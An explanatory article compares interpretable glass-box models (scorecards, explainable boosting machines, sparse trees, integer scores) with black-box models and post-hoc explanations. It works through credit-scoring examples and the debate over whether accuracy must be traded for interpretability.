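# Glass-box and black-box machine learning models in production, and the tools for inspecting them

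## What separates a glass-box model from a black-box model?

A machine learning model makes predictions using a procedure that a computer has worked out from past cases. Banks use such models to decide who gets credit, hospitals use them to estimate which patients are in danger, and American courts use them to estimate who is likely to reoffend. A glass-box model has a structure that shows exactly how it makes each prediction, so a person can follow the steps from input to output. Many researchers call such a model "inherently interpretable". People can see the inputs and outputs of a black-box model but cannot follow its computation, either because it is too complex or because its owner withholds it. They study black boxes by applying separate methods after training. These methods produce post-hoc explanations.

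The choice between the two is most open for tabular data, which is data in rows and columns, such as loan applications or patient records. Each input column, such as income, age or number of late payments, is a feature. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that nobody knows of a glass-box design for language models and many other modern models, which often leaves post-hoc methods as the only tools.

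### One refused loan, two models

The credit-scoring company FICO published records of 10,459 applications for a line of credit against a home. Each record has 23 features and a column showing whether the applicant fell more than 90 days behind on payments within two years. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, fitted several models to a random three quarters of the records, the training data, and held back the rest as test data. Test data is needed because a flexible model can do well on its training data by memorising chance patterns that don't hold in new records.

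One of their models is a scorecard, the traditional tool of the trade. It has 16 characteristics and a short table of points for each. Every applicant starts at 385, and a higher score means a safer loan. Four of the entries come out like this for an invented applicant:

| Characteristic | Applicant | Row of the scorecard | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate | 65 | 67.1 or below | −11 |
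| Average months on file | 50 | 59.3 or below | −13 |
| Share of revolving credit in use | 70% | above 59.4% | −13 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 15 | 11.2 to 23.1 | 0 |

The deductions bring the applicant down to 348. On the scale Bücker and colleagues chose, 500 points means odds of 50 to 1 in favour of repayment, and every 20 points doubles the odds. At 385 the odds are about 0.93 to 1, which fits the 52% of people in the data who fell seriously behind. At 348 the odds are about 0.26 to 1, or roughly an 80% chance of falling seriously behind, assuming the other twelve characteristics cancel out.

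The lender refuses, and anyone with the table can see why and work out what would have helped. If the applicant had been using 25% of the available credit, that characteristic would have added 8 points instead of subtracting 13, and the odds of repayment would have slightly more than doubled. The same change would add 21 points to any applicant's score, because a scorecard simply adds up the points for each characteristic.

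A gradient-boosted tree model would score the same application by adding up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on features that ends in a number, and each new tree is fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Bücker and colleagues used XGBoost, a popular package for gradient boosting, to build a model of 1,515 trees, each up to five tests deep. Scoring one applicant can take up to 7,575 tests, and the trees may hold as many as 48,480 end values in total.

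Nothing here is secret. The lender can print every tree and check every sum. But there is no row for credit use. The feature can turn up in hundreds of trees, at different thresholds and after different earlier tests, so its contribution depends on everything else about the applicant. The lender can rerun the model with 25% in place of 70% and watch the score move, but that answer is good for this applicant only. (On these data the elaborate models ranked applicants only slightly better than the scorecard did.)

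### Too complex, or withheld

The boosted model is a black box because of its size. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also applies the term to any proprietary function, however simple. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Experts designed it from surveys, with more than 130 factors, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. In lending, Equifax and Wells Fargo both kept their models proprietary, according to *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021).

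Publishing a model ends its secrecy but doesn't make it any simpler. An analyst who faces a complex but open model at least knows which features go in and what form the function has, while an outsider may not even be able to query a secret one. Rudin also notes that a short secret model is easy to reverse-engineer, so an owner who wants to keep it secret has a reason to make it complicated. Whether a model counts as a glass box depends on a person's access to it. The scorecard is a glass box to the bank's staff but a black box to an applicant who receives only a refusal letter.

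Neural networks are the standard example of models that are black boxes because of their complexity. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each layer. The arithmetic is basic, but a large language model has billions of weights, and hardly any of them means anything on its own.

### Explanations that come afterwards

A glass-box model is its own explanation. A post-hoc explanation is a separate description of the model, usually a summary or a simpler stand-in. SHAP and LIME, two well-known methods, describe a single prediction by giving each feature a share in it. Because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, it may not match what the model computes, a problem that does not arise with the scorecard. An explanation that does match is called faithful.

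A model can reproduce a black box's outputs without computing them the same way. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a fitted model can reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does.

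Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. This argument applies to stand-ins that aim to copy the whole model, but not to narrower claims. For example, "Cutting this applicant's credit use to 25% raises the score by a given amount" can be true of a black box. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow for such claims by asking that an explanation be verifiably consistent with either the model or the specific behaviour it describes. They add that a correct explanation can still be too coarse to give any insight.

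Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) distinguishes global explanations, which summarise a model's overall structure, from local ones, which concern a single prediction. In a global example, Bücker and colleagues shuffled the external risk estimate among applicants and measured how often a boosted model of 10,000 trees then ranked a defaulter as safer than a reliable payer. The share of such mistakes rose from 25% to over 28%. This shows the bank that the feature matters, but it doesn't explain why a particular applicant was refused.

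An explanation that is accurate for one case can also mislead about the model as a whole, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) criticizes most of the methods then available for this. In the scorecard, for example, cutting the invented applicant's credit use from 70% to 61% does not change the score, because both values fall in the same row. A local explanation that credit use makes no difference here would be correct, but it would be badly wrong as a description of the whole model.

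A model can be too long to read, yet some of its decisions can still have short, exact explanations. Rudin imagines a lender with hundreds of refusal rules, any one of which is sufficient. One rule might refuse applicants with at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts. The lender needs to show a refused applicant only the rule that applied, but to explain an approval, it would have to show that none of the hundreds applied.

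### Three senses of transparency, and a matter of degree

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) replaces the vague idea that a person can follow a model with three more specific properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. Its training is algorithmically transparent if people understand how the learning algorithm behaves and can prove, for instance, that it will settle on a single solution. Linear models meet this third condition, but deep neural networks do not.

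A sparse decision tree with a handful of tests is simulatable. So is the pair of rules that IBM researchers used to win a FICO contest on the same loan data. In *TED* (2018), an applicant with 23 or more satisfactory accounts is a good risk if the external estimate is at least 70 and credit use is at most 63%. An applicant with 22 or fewer needs an estimate of at least 76 and credit use of at most 78%. The invented applicant, who has 15 such accounts, fails only because the estimate is 65. FICO's judging came close to a direct test of simulatability. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), data scientists saw the explanations without the model's predictions and had to work out what the model would predict, and the two rules scored highest.

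A generalized additive model (GAM) is decomposable because it adds up one learned curve per feature. A reader can look at the curve for credit use and see what each level contributes, whatever the values of the other features. But few people could add up thirty curves in their heads. The scorecard is in effect a GAM whose curves are step functions, and it is short enough to work through on paper.

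Nearest neighbours has no formula. It stores the training data, finds the past applicants most similar to the new one, and predicts whatever happened to most of them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) both class it as algorithmically transparent. In these later works, the term means that the route from input to output can be inspected, whereas Lipton meant the route from data to model. Nearest neighbours easily meets the later definition, but the model is the entire training set, 7,844 people in the FICO case, and "similar" means close on 23 features at once.

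A model can be simulatable without being decomposable, although *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three properties as nested, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. For example, a reader could apply a three-line rule about features named V7 and V12 without being able to say what its parts meant. Even the scorecard has this problem to a small degree. Its external risk estimate, judging by its name, is the output of some other scoring system, so a reader can't tell from the scorecard how that estimate was calculated.

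These properties are all matters of degree. A decision tree with 5,000 nodes has about 2,500 end points, each with its own rule. If the tree is well balanced, anyone can trace a single prediction through about a dozen tests. But no reader could tell from the full set of rules how the tree treats older applicants or whether it contains a blunder, even though it is formally as readable as a tree with five nodes. Lipton allows for this by separating the size of the model from the length of one calculation, and concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature. A deep tree, or a linear model with enough features, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

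Moshkovitz and colleagues' definition of a glass box requires "human-scale complexity" and so would exclude the big tree. The upper limit of human scale is less clear. Rudin cites an old psychology finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to six levels, so each path has at most six tests, but a tree can have up to 64 end points. Expertise also matters. Sokol and Vogt observe that a model whose structure follows the rules of a specialist field can be unintelligible to people outside it.

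### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

Rudin calls glass-box models interpretable and uses "explainable machine learning" to mean a black box with a second model attached. Many researchers use these terms differently. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects definitions from 13 works, including one by Miller that equates the two terms. Broniatowski nearly reverses Rudin's usage, defining an explanation as an accurate description of the mechanism behind an output and an interpretation as what a person takes the output to mean for the purpose at hand.

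Practitioners are no more agreed. Of the 15 people whose interviews appear in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven thought the words interchangeable. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the terminology inconsistent. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model go through 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences, and only 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation was supposed to achieve. (The language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a small sample of 25 answers, so the figure is approximate.)

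Product names add to the confusion. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a software package that clearly separates "glassbox" models from "blackbox" explanation techniques. But the package's main glass-box model, a kind of GAM, is called the explainable boosting machine, so a buyer who hears that a system is explainable still has to ask whether the explanation is the model itself or something added to it.

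### From training to retraining

A model is in production once an organisation uses it to make live decisions. Developers train it first, and validators or auditors then test it on data it has not seen and question its logic. After release, the team monitors its predictions and retrains it on newer data when they get worse. Some decline is expected. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits, without becoming more likely to repay, and that a model trained before they started doing this will then overestimate their creditworthiness. Changes like this, in the incoming data or in how the data relate to the outcome, are called drift. Retraining produces a new model, which someone then has to read or explain again.

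Developers want explanations to find faults, and validators want them to judge whether the model is sound. Loan officers and other decision makers want to know when to overrule the model. People affected by a decision want to contest it or change the next one, and regulators want to check that the law is being followed. Among the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 58.8% had wanted to understand patterns in data and 52.9% to debug a model, while only three people (8.8%) mentioned complying with regulations.

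## How do glass-box models make their predictions?

The scorecard in the loan example turns each characteristic into points and adds the points up. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), the main glass-box model in the InterpretML package, works the same way with many more numbers. It is a GAM whose curves come from boosting small decision trees. Nori and colleagues give its formula:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

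Here y is the outcome, say 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. E[y] is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of default. The x's are the applicant's features. The intercept b₀ is a starting score shared by all applicants. Each fⱼ is a curve that converts the value of one feature into a contribution to the score, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface that does this for a pair of features. For yes-or-no outcomes, the link function g converts the probability to log-odds, a scale on which the contributions can be added. For a quantity such as a house price, the model can usually add the contributions without a conversion.

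### One applicant, added up

The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, so a 50% risk means odds of 1 and a 20% risk means odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at a risk of 50%, negative below it and positive above it, and they have no upper or lower limit. The model adds contributions on this scale because their sum can be any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds. The scorecard used the same scale in different units and with the signs reversed, since every 20 points doubled the odds of repayment.

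Suppose a lender has a small EBM with three features and no pair terms. One applicant's score comes out like this:

| Term | Contribution | Log-odds so far | Risk of default so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| Income | +0.4 | −1.6 | 17% |
| Credit use | +0.9 | −0.7 | 33% |
| Length of credit history | −0.3 | −1.0 | 27% |

To turn the total of −1.0 back into a probability, the software computes 1 / (1 + e^1.0), which is 0.27.

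The order of the rows affects the percentages along the way but not the contributions. Credit use adds 0.9 for anyone with the same credit use as this applicant, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5, but its effect on the probability varies from person to person. It raises this applicant's risk by 14 percentage points, from 13% to 27%. For a very safe applicant whose total would otherwise be −4.0, the same 0.9 raises the risk from 1.8% to only 4.3%.

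### How training produces the curves

At the start of training, the algorithm divides each feature's range into bins that hold similar numbers of records. By default, a feature gets up to 1,024 bins, according to *Hyperparameters*, the tuning guide for the InterpretML package. The algorithm then treats all values in a bin alike.

Every past borrower then gets the same starting score, the log-odds of default in the training data. If 12% of them defaulted, that score is −2.0. The prediction of 12% is too high for everyone who repaid and much too low for everyone who defaulted, and these errors are called residuals. The algorithm fits a tiny decision tree to the residuals using only one feature, such as credit use. By default the tree makes a single cut. Suppose a third of the borrowers use more than 60% of their available credit, and 20% of that group defaulted, compared with 8% of the others.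 A tree that cuts at 60% will raise the score for borrowers above the cut and lower it for those below.

Training adds only a small fraction of this correction, 1.5% by default. The algorithm then recomputes the residuals and moves on to the next feature, returning to the first after it reaches the last. This can continue for thousands of rounds. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) trained an EBM to predict where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. They allowed up to 5,000 rounds but stopped once 50 in a row brought no improvement on validation records kept out of the fitting.

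The small steps matter when features overlap. If the algorithm took the whole correction from credit use at once, it would leave little for a related feature, such as the number of cards near their limit, to explain. The effect would then go to whichever column came first. With steps of 1.5%, the algorithm alternates between related features and spreads the effect across them.

Strict rotation is no longer the default, although the package's general description still presents it that way. The default changed in version 0.5.1, released in February 2024, according to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page. Most steps are now "greedy", meaning the algorithm picks whichever feature helps most at that moment, and some early rounds smooth the curves. According to the same page, this can improve accuracy but may also change the curves. A team that retrains an old model with a new version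 of the package can therefore get different graphs from the same data.

The package repeats the whole procedure on 14 random subsets of the data, each leaving out 15% of the records, and averages the 14 versions of every curve. Averaging makes the curves depend less on which records happened to be in any one subset, and the spread between the versions provides error bars.

The EBM adds pair terms after fitting the single-feature curves. These terms capture what separate curves can't, for example that heavy credit use is a worse sign in someone with a short credit history. Caruana (2020), one of the EBM's developers, describes the steps. The algorithm freezes the single-feature curves and computes their remaining errors. A fast search then ranks every possible pair by how well it accounts for these errors. The user decides how many pairs to keep, and the same boosting procedure fits a surface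 to each. The 23 features of the FICO loan data form 253 possible pairs. The tuning guide's default for yes-or-no outcomes is three pairs per feature, which would keep 69 of them.

Finally, the package shifts every curve and surface so that its average over the training data is zero, and moves the difference into the intercept. Hsiao and colleagues point out that without this step, a model with an intercept of 5 could make exactly the same predictions as one with an intercept of 8 and lower curves, so a single contribution couldn't be interpreted on its own. After the shift, a contribution of +0.9 for credit use means that credit use contributes 0.9 more than it does on average.

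### Why the finished model is a set of tables

Each tree adds one number to all the bins on one side of a cut and another number to the bins on the other side. After training, the software adds up thousands of these trees to get a single total for each bin, then discards the trees and keeps a table with one row per bin. A pair term becomes a grid with up to 64 bins on each side. XGBoost's trees can't be reduced to a table this way because each one tests several features, and a table with a dimension for every feature would be far too large.

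To score an applicant, the software looks up one value for each term and adds them up. Nori and colleagues report that EBMs are somewhat slower to train than similar models but among the fastest at prediction time.

An EBM can be large. On the FICO data, 23 curves of 1,024 bins and 69 grids of 4,096 cells would hold about 306,000 numbers, roughly six times as many as the 48,480 end values in the boosted model that served as the black box. This is an upper limit, since many features have far fewer than 1,024 distinct values. People can read the EBM because its numbers lie along curves and a change in one feature affects only the terms that contain it.

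Each table has an extra row for missing values, but the graphs leave it out, according to InterpretML's *EBM Internals* page, so a reviewer who looks only at the graphs won't see its effect. In the page's toy example, which has four records, a missing value for one feature adds 12.6 to the log-odds, enough on its own to make the prediction nearly certain. The page recommends looking up the score in the table or recoding missing values as an extreme number, such as −1000, so that they appear on the graph.

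### Trees, point scores and formulas

People read an EBM one curve at a time. A model has to be small for people to take it in all at once, and several training methods include size in the optimisation problem. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe the general approach as minimising the model's average error plus a penalty for being hard to interpret.

The usual way to build a decision tree is to pick the best first split, then the best split within each part, and never go back. Such a method will miss a split that looks poor by itself but would have set up two excellent ones. Optimal methods such as GOSDT look for the tree with the lowest value of

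share of training cases misclassified + C × number of leaves

A leaf is an end point of the tree, and C is the penalty the user sets for each leaf. With C at 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects the predictions for at least 1% of the training cases, or about 78 of the 7,844 people in the FICO training data.

Even with a few dozen yes-or-no features, there are too many possible trees to try them all, so the search uses bounds to rule trees out. Suppose the best tree so far misclassifies 20% of cases with five leaves, for a total of 0.25. No tree with 25 or more leaves can beat that, even if it makes no errors, because the leaves alone add 0.25. Bounds also apply to half-built trees. If a tree's finished leaves already misclassify 22% of all cases, and it will have at least four leaves, its total will be at least 0.26. The algorithm can discard every tree that starts this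 way without building any of them. It also stores its solutions to smaller problems, because the same group of applicants appears in many different trees. If the search runs to the end, it proves that no better tree exists for this dataset and this value of C.

In an example from Rudin and colleagues, the standard step-by-step algorithm grew a tree with 16 leaves that got 69% of the test cases right on a classic problem called Monk 2, while GOSDT's tree had 9 leaves and got 73% right. But the guarantee covers only the training data, and the search takes a lot of computation. Every input has to be a yes-or-no feature, so age becomes "over 30", "over 31" and so on, and the running time often grows exponentially with the number of these features. As of 2021, Rudin and colleagues thought the search could handle thousands of records and tens of yes-or-no features within about ten minutes.

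An integer scoring system is similar to an EBM but smaller, with a few yes-or-no features and whole-number points. One system for sleep apnea gives a patient 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, 2 more if the index is at least 40, and −6 for being female. Patients who score above 1 are referred for testing. A 62-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 31 scores 4, so she is referred. If her blood pressure were normal, she would score 0 and would not be referred.

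The easy way to make such a score is to fit an ordinary regression and round the coefficients, but this can ruin the predictions. Rudin and colleagues imagine a model with two coefficients of 5.3 and 6.1 and many others of about 0.3 or less. Rounding keeps the two large ones and removes the rest, although twenty removed features with coefficients of 0.25 could together matter about as much as one of those kept. RiskSLIM avoids this by searching directly for the best whole numbers, with a penalty for each feature used and bounds to shorten the search. It produced the 2HELPS2B score, which intensive care units use in treating patients.

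Symbolic regression searches for a formula without starting from a template, combining features and constants with operations such as multiplication and square roots. PySR, the package that Billa and colleagues tested, keeps a population of formulas, alters and recombines the better ones over many generations, and reports the best one it has found at each level of complexity. A made-up result might be 3.1 × credit use ÷ √(years of credit history). This formula is short enough to work out by hand, and it includes an interaction that an EBM would need a pair term to capture. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best formula, and even a short formula can be hard to make sense of. The search is also slow. Billa and colleagues found that models built to be small generally took much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

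### Reading and changing a curve

The Christchurch model had five curves and ten surfaces, and the researchers could check each one against what engineers know. One curve lowered the predicted risk where groundwater was less than 0.7 metres down, but shallow groundwater should raise the risk because it saturates more of the soil that can liquefy. Hsiao and colleagues checked the records behind that part of the curve and found only 21 sites, 2 of which had spread. They suspect that something missing from the data, such as soil type, kept the other 19 from spreading.

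Post-hoc methods can reveal a problem like this in a black box. Hsiao had earlier found that an XGBoost model predicted less spreading under stronger shaking. But that model had no single place to correct the error, whereas an EBM stores the faulty stretch as a few rows of a table.

One fix is to force the curve to be monotonic, meaning it never falls or never rises. InterpretML has a function that replaces a curve with the closest monotonic one by averaging the scores of neighbouring bins that are out of order. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 in three equally full bins become 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The documentation recommends doing this after training. If a team imposes the constraint during training, the algorithm may move the forbidden pattern to the curve of a correlated feature, where the team is unlikely to look for it. The function also doesn't change pair terms, so a lender that wants to guarantee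 that a higher income never hurts an applicant has to keep income out of every pair.

Hsiao and colleagues made a more selective repair. They kept the parts of each curve that made physical sense, fitted monotonic curves to them, and replaced the rest with the fitted curves. They rebuilt the implausible parts of the surfaces in a similar way. Accuracy fell by 4–5%. It is hard to know how much of that is a real loss, because the test sites come from the same earthquake and presumably have the same gap in their data. A model that fits Christchurch's unusual sites will score better there but could do worse elsewhere.

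Experts can also redraw a curve by hand. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, an editor for people who don't write code. A physician on the team used it to edit a model, trained on records of 26,564 children, that predicted who would receive treatment for sepsis. The curve for temperature had a spike around 96°F that made no physiological sense, and the physician replaced it with a straight line. The physician also flattened a dip between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors delay treatment in that range to see whether fever medicine works, in which case the dip would reflect the timing of treatment rather than lower danger. Above 104°F, the physician removed several smaller dips by making the curve rise throughout, out of concern that the model might not flag a very sick child whose temperature fell within one.

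These edits make the model rely less on its data, which record who was treated, and more on a physician's judgement of who is in danger. Because that judgement can also be wrong, GAM Changer recomputes accuracy after every edit, both overall and for chosen subgroups, and shows what else the affected patients have in common. For instance, smoothing the risk curve for the very old, an edit like one the team tried on a pneumonia model, affects more women than men. The editor also keeps a log where users can record their reasons, and requires them to confirm every change before saving.

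### What a clear curve can hide

Suppose credit use and the number of cards near their limit rise and fall together almost perfectly. A model that gives heavy borrowers +0.9 for credit use and nothing for their cards will make nearly the same predictions as one that gives them +0.45 for each. So will a model that gives them +1.4 for credit use and −0.5 for their cards, but someone reading that model would conclude that having cards near their limit is a good sign. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared many algorithms for training GAMs in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* and found that they can learn different and even contradictory models that are equally accurate.

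When features overlap, the model a team gets depends on how the training algorithm divides an effect among them. An algorithm that cycles through the features in small steps tends to spread the effect across them, which avoids absurd curves but can make each feature look unimportant. An algorithm that uses as few features as possible assigns the whole effect to one of them. Chang and colleagues found that these sparse models can miss patterns and be unfair to rare groups, probably because a feature that matters only to a few people adds little to overall accuracy and gets dropped. They judged tree-based GAMs, the family that includes the EBM, to be the most trustworthy.

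Error bars don't solve this problem, because they show how much a curve moves when the same algorithm runs on a different sample of the data. If the algorithm always splits an effect the same way, the bars will be narrow even though the split is arbitrary.

A curve can also be stable and easy to read but useless as a guide to action. The groundwater curve predicts well enough for the sites it came from, but it is not a reason to raise the water table to keep the ground firm. Likewise, when Lipton's borrowers have their credit limits raised, they move along the debt-ratio curve without becoming any safer. The curve describes how risk differed among past borrowers. Only an experiment or careful causal reasoning can show what happens when one borrower changes.

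An EBM can also have too many terms to inspect. In *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, Greenwell trained an EBM with default settings on insurance records with 85 features and got 162 terms, 77 of them pairs. With the tuning guide's three pairs per feature, it would have 340. That is too many graphs to study carefully, and Greenwell concedes that an EBM with hundreds of terms is much less transparent. The tuning guide suggests starting with more pairs than the team wants and then dropping the least important. This helps, but a term with a small average effect can still decide the prediction for a few people.

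### Newer designs

Much recent work tries to keep the benefit of pair terms while giving people less to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the example of a bicycle rental model in which the hour of the day has one curve and seven surfaces, so a reader would have to combine eight plots to see how rentals depend on the hour. The paper's alternative, CALM, gives a feature several curves and a simple rule for choosing between them. The hour gets one curve for working days, which peaks at the morning and evening commute, and one for days off, which has a single broad hump around midday.

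To find these rules, CALM's training first fits a black box and identifies features whose effect varies a lot from case to case. It grows a small tree for each of these features to find conditions under which the effect varies less, keeps the most important trees, and then fits the curves to the data. Across 24 datasets, the models needed about eight more curves than a plain GAM. In a 25-person study, participants read these plots more accurately than the heatmaps usually used for pair terms.

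If a rule switches the temperature curve between day and night, the prediction can jump at the hour of the switch, and the curve for the hour doesn't include that jump. The designers mark such places with a dotted line and an arrow. CALM also can't find any interaction that the black box missed.

In *BAM*, Koike (2026) objects that an EBM's surfaces are too jagged for an expert to check. BAM has no single-feature curves, only a limited number of pair terms, and each term has to be one smooth hill or valley with a centre, height, tilt and a width in each direction. In a three-term model of who survived the Titanic, one passenger's score is −0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097, or about −1.92, which means a 13% chance of survival, and almost all of that score comes from one pair term. The restriction is a drawback when the real pattern has several peaks, as with commuting hours, because the model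 then has to build it from several hills. Training also depends heavily on its random starting point, so Koike runs it ten times and keeps the version that fits the training data best.

*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) drops the pairs and simplifies the curves. When the outcome is a category, each numerical feature gets at most one low cutoff and one high cutoff, and a cutoff stays only if people beyond it have a clearly different rate of the outcome. In data on liver disease, one rule picks out patients with a bilirubin level of at least 5.94 mg/dL, 58% of whom had the most advanced stage, compared with 35% of all patients. The top of the normal range is 1.2 mg/dL, and Zhao and Welsch stress that their cutoffs are not diagnostic thresholds. A missing value triggers no rules and adds nothing to the score. This makes the model's behaviour with incomplete records easier to predict than that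 of an EBM, which learns a separate score for missing values.

*Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the form of the EBM but changes its training, replacing the running sum of trees with a moving average. The curves then converge to a solution that statisticians can analyse, so a team can calculate error bars without refitting the model many times. The paper also proves that, if the true effects add up and have no sudden jumps, the squared error shrinks in proportion to p/n^(2/3), where p is the number of features and n the number of records. With eight times as many records, the squared error falls to about a quarter.

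Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, use an automatic search to choose the model's settings. In one experiment on census data, the search penalised any gap between the shares of men and women whom the model predicted to have high incomes. Sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, and accuracy hardly changed. The lower ranking is only limited evidence of fairness, because a feature can become less important without the gap closing. The same data record whether someone is a husband or a wife, so a model can pick up a person's sex from another curve.

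Liyanage and Thayasivam also tried training the EBM on top of starting scores from another model, for cases where few records have known outcomes. A neural network compresses the features, a simple regression turns the result into a starting score for each person, and the EBM learns only the corrections. Accuracy barely changed on any of the three datasets. No table or curve shows how the starting score was calculated, so part of every prediction comes from a neural network that nobody can interpret.

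## How much accuracy does a glass-box model give up?

On the FICO loan data, the elaborate models ranked applicants only slightly better than the scorecard. Researchers disagree about whether that is typical. The usual assumption is that more readable models are less accurate. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), an early comparison of GAMs, assumes that complex models are accurate but unreadable. It presents GAMs as a middle course, more accurate than simple linear models but still readable. According to *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), many practitioners are reluctant to give up a black box's accuracy and would rather add explanations afterwards.

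Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. The claim covers structured data whose columns, such as age or number of past strokes, are each informative on their own. Rudin argues that once such data is well prepared, boosted trees and neural networks often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. Rudin allows that some high-stakes application might need a black box, but had not come across one in work on healthcare, criminal justice, power grids and credit.

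Among other criticisms, Rudin argues that people believe in the trade-off without evidence. A chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows accuracy falling as models get easier to explain, but it isn't based on data and its axes have no units. Rudin also doubts that anyone could fairly compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 neural network and attribute the difference in accuracy to readability.

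In Rudin's main example, a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses 130 or more factors. That result alone could just mean that COMPAS is a poor black box. Stronger evidence comes from comparisons across many crime types and definitions of reoffending, in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate. A long questionnaire also creates more chances for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 2% of two-item forms. A benchmark with clean inputs doesn't measure the effect of these errors.

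Rudin also argues that teams can improve accuracy by reading their models to find and correct faults in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the records included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by correcting the data in this way, and its most accurate predictors were sparse models.

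This is a good reason to build a readable model but a weaker reason to release one, because cleaner data also helps a black box. A team could use an EBM to find the faults, then train boosted trees on the repaired records. That would apparently have gained little in New York, but this was only one project, and no second team tested that approach.

Rudin and colleagues concede that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy to some degree, particularly in extremely small models. The loss therefore depends on the kind of glass-box model. A scorecard that fits on a page is likely to give up more accuracy than an EBM with a hundred curves.

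### The Rashomon set

Why would a simple model ever match a complicated one? The statistician Leo Breiman suggested that many datasets have a great number of different models with almost the same accuracy. The name for such a group, the Rashomon set, comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a class of models F and an average error L, the set contains every model f in F for which

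L(f) ≤ L(best model in F) + ε

where ε is the loss of accuracy that the user is willing to ignore. If the best model misclassifies 20% of cases and ε is one percentage point, every model that misclassifies 21% or fewer belongs to the set. The models in the previous section that divided one effect differently between credit use and cards near their limit would all be members.

Rudin and colleagues cite a result by Semenova and others that a large Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as good as the best one, is more likely to contain an interpretable model. As an invented example, suppose a class contains a million models, 1,000 of them short enough to read, and the readable ones are no better or worse than the rest. If one model in 100 is in the Rashomon set, the chance that the set contains no readable model is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. That chance rises to 37% if one model in 1,000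 is in the set, and to 99% if one in 100,000 is.

The argument only works if the set is large, and nobody knows in advance whether it is. It probably is when the outcome is noisy. For example, whether someone repays a loan depends partly on illnesses and job losses that the data doesn't record. Once a model has captured the main patterns in such data, a more complicated one can't predict much better.

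The argument also depends on readable models being about as accurate as other members of their class. They may not be if the outcome depends on many features acting together. Even if a good simple model exists, researchers still have to find it, which is why they put so much work into search algorithms such as GOSDT.

In this definition, "best" means the best in class F. If a new kind of model outside F is much more accurate, the members of the set will still be nearly tied in accuracy, but none will be close to the best available model.

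### Studies up to early 2026

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model extensively, using 68,500 runs in all, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. Several of the same researchers had reached the same conclusion in an earlier comparison of five GAMs with six traditional models, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published in summary.

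"No strict trade-off" means that a team doesn't need a black box to get high accuracy. The best GAM may still be less accurate than the best black box on some datasets, and 20 datasets are too few to show how often that happens.

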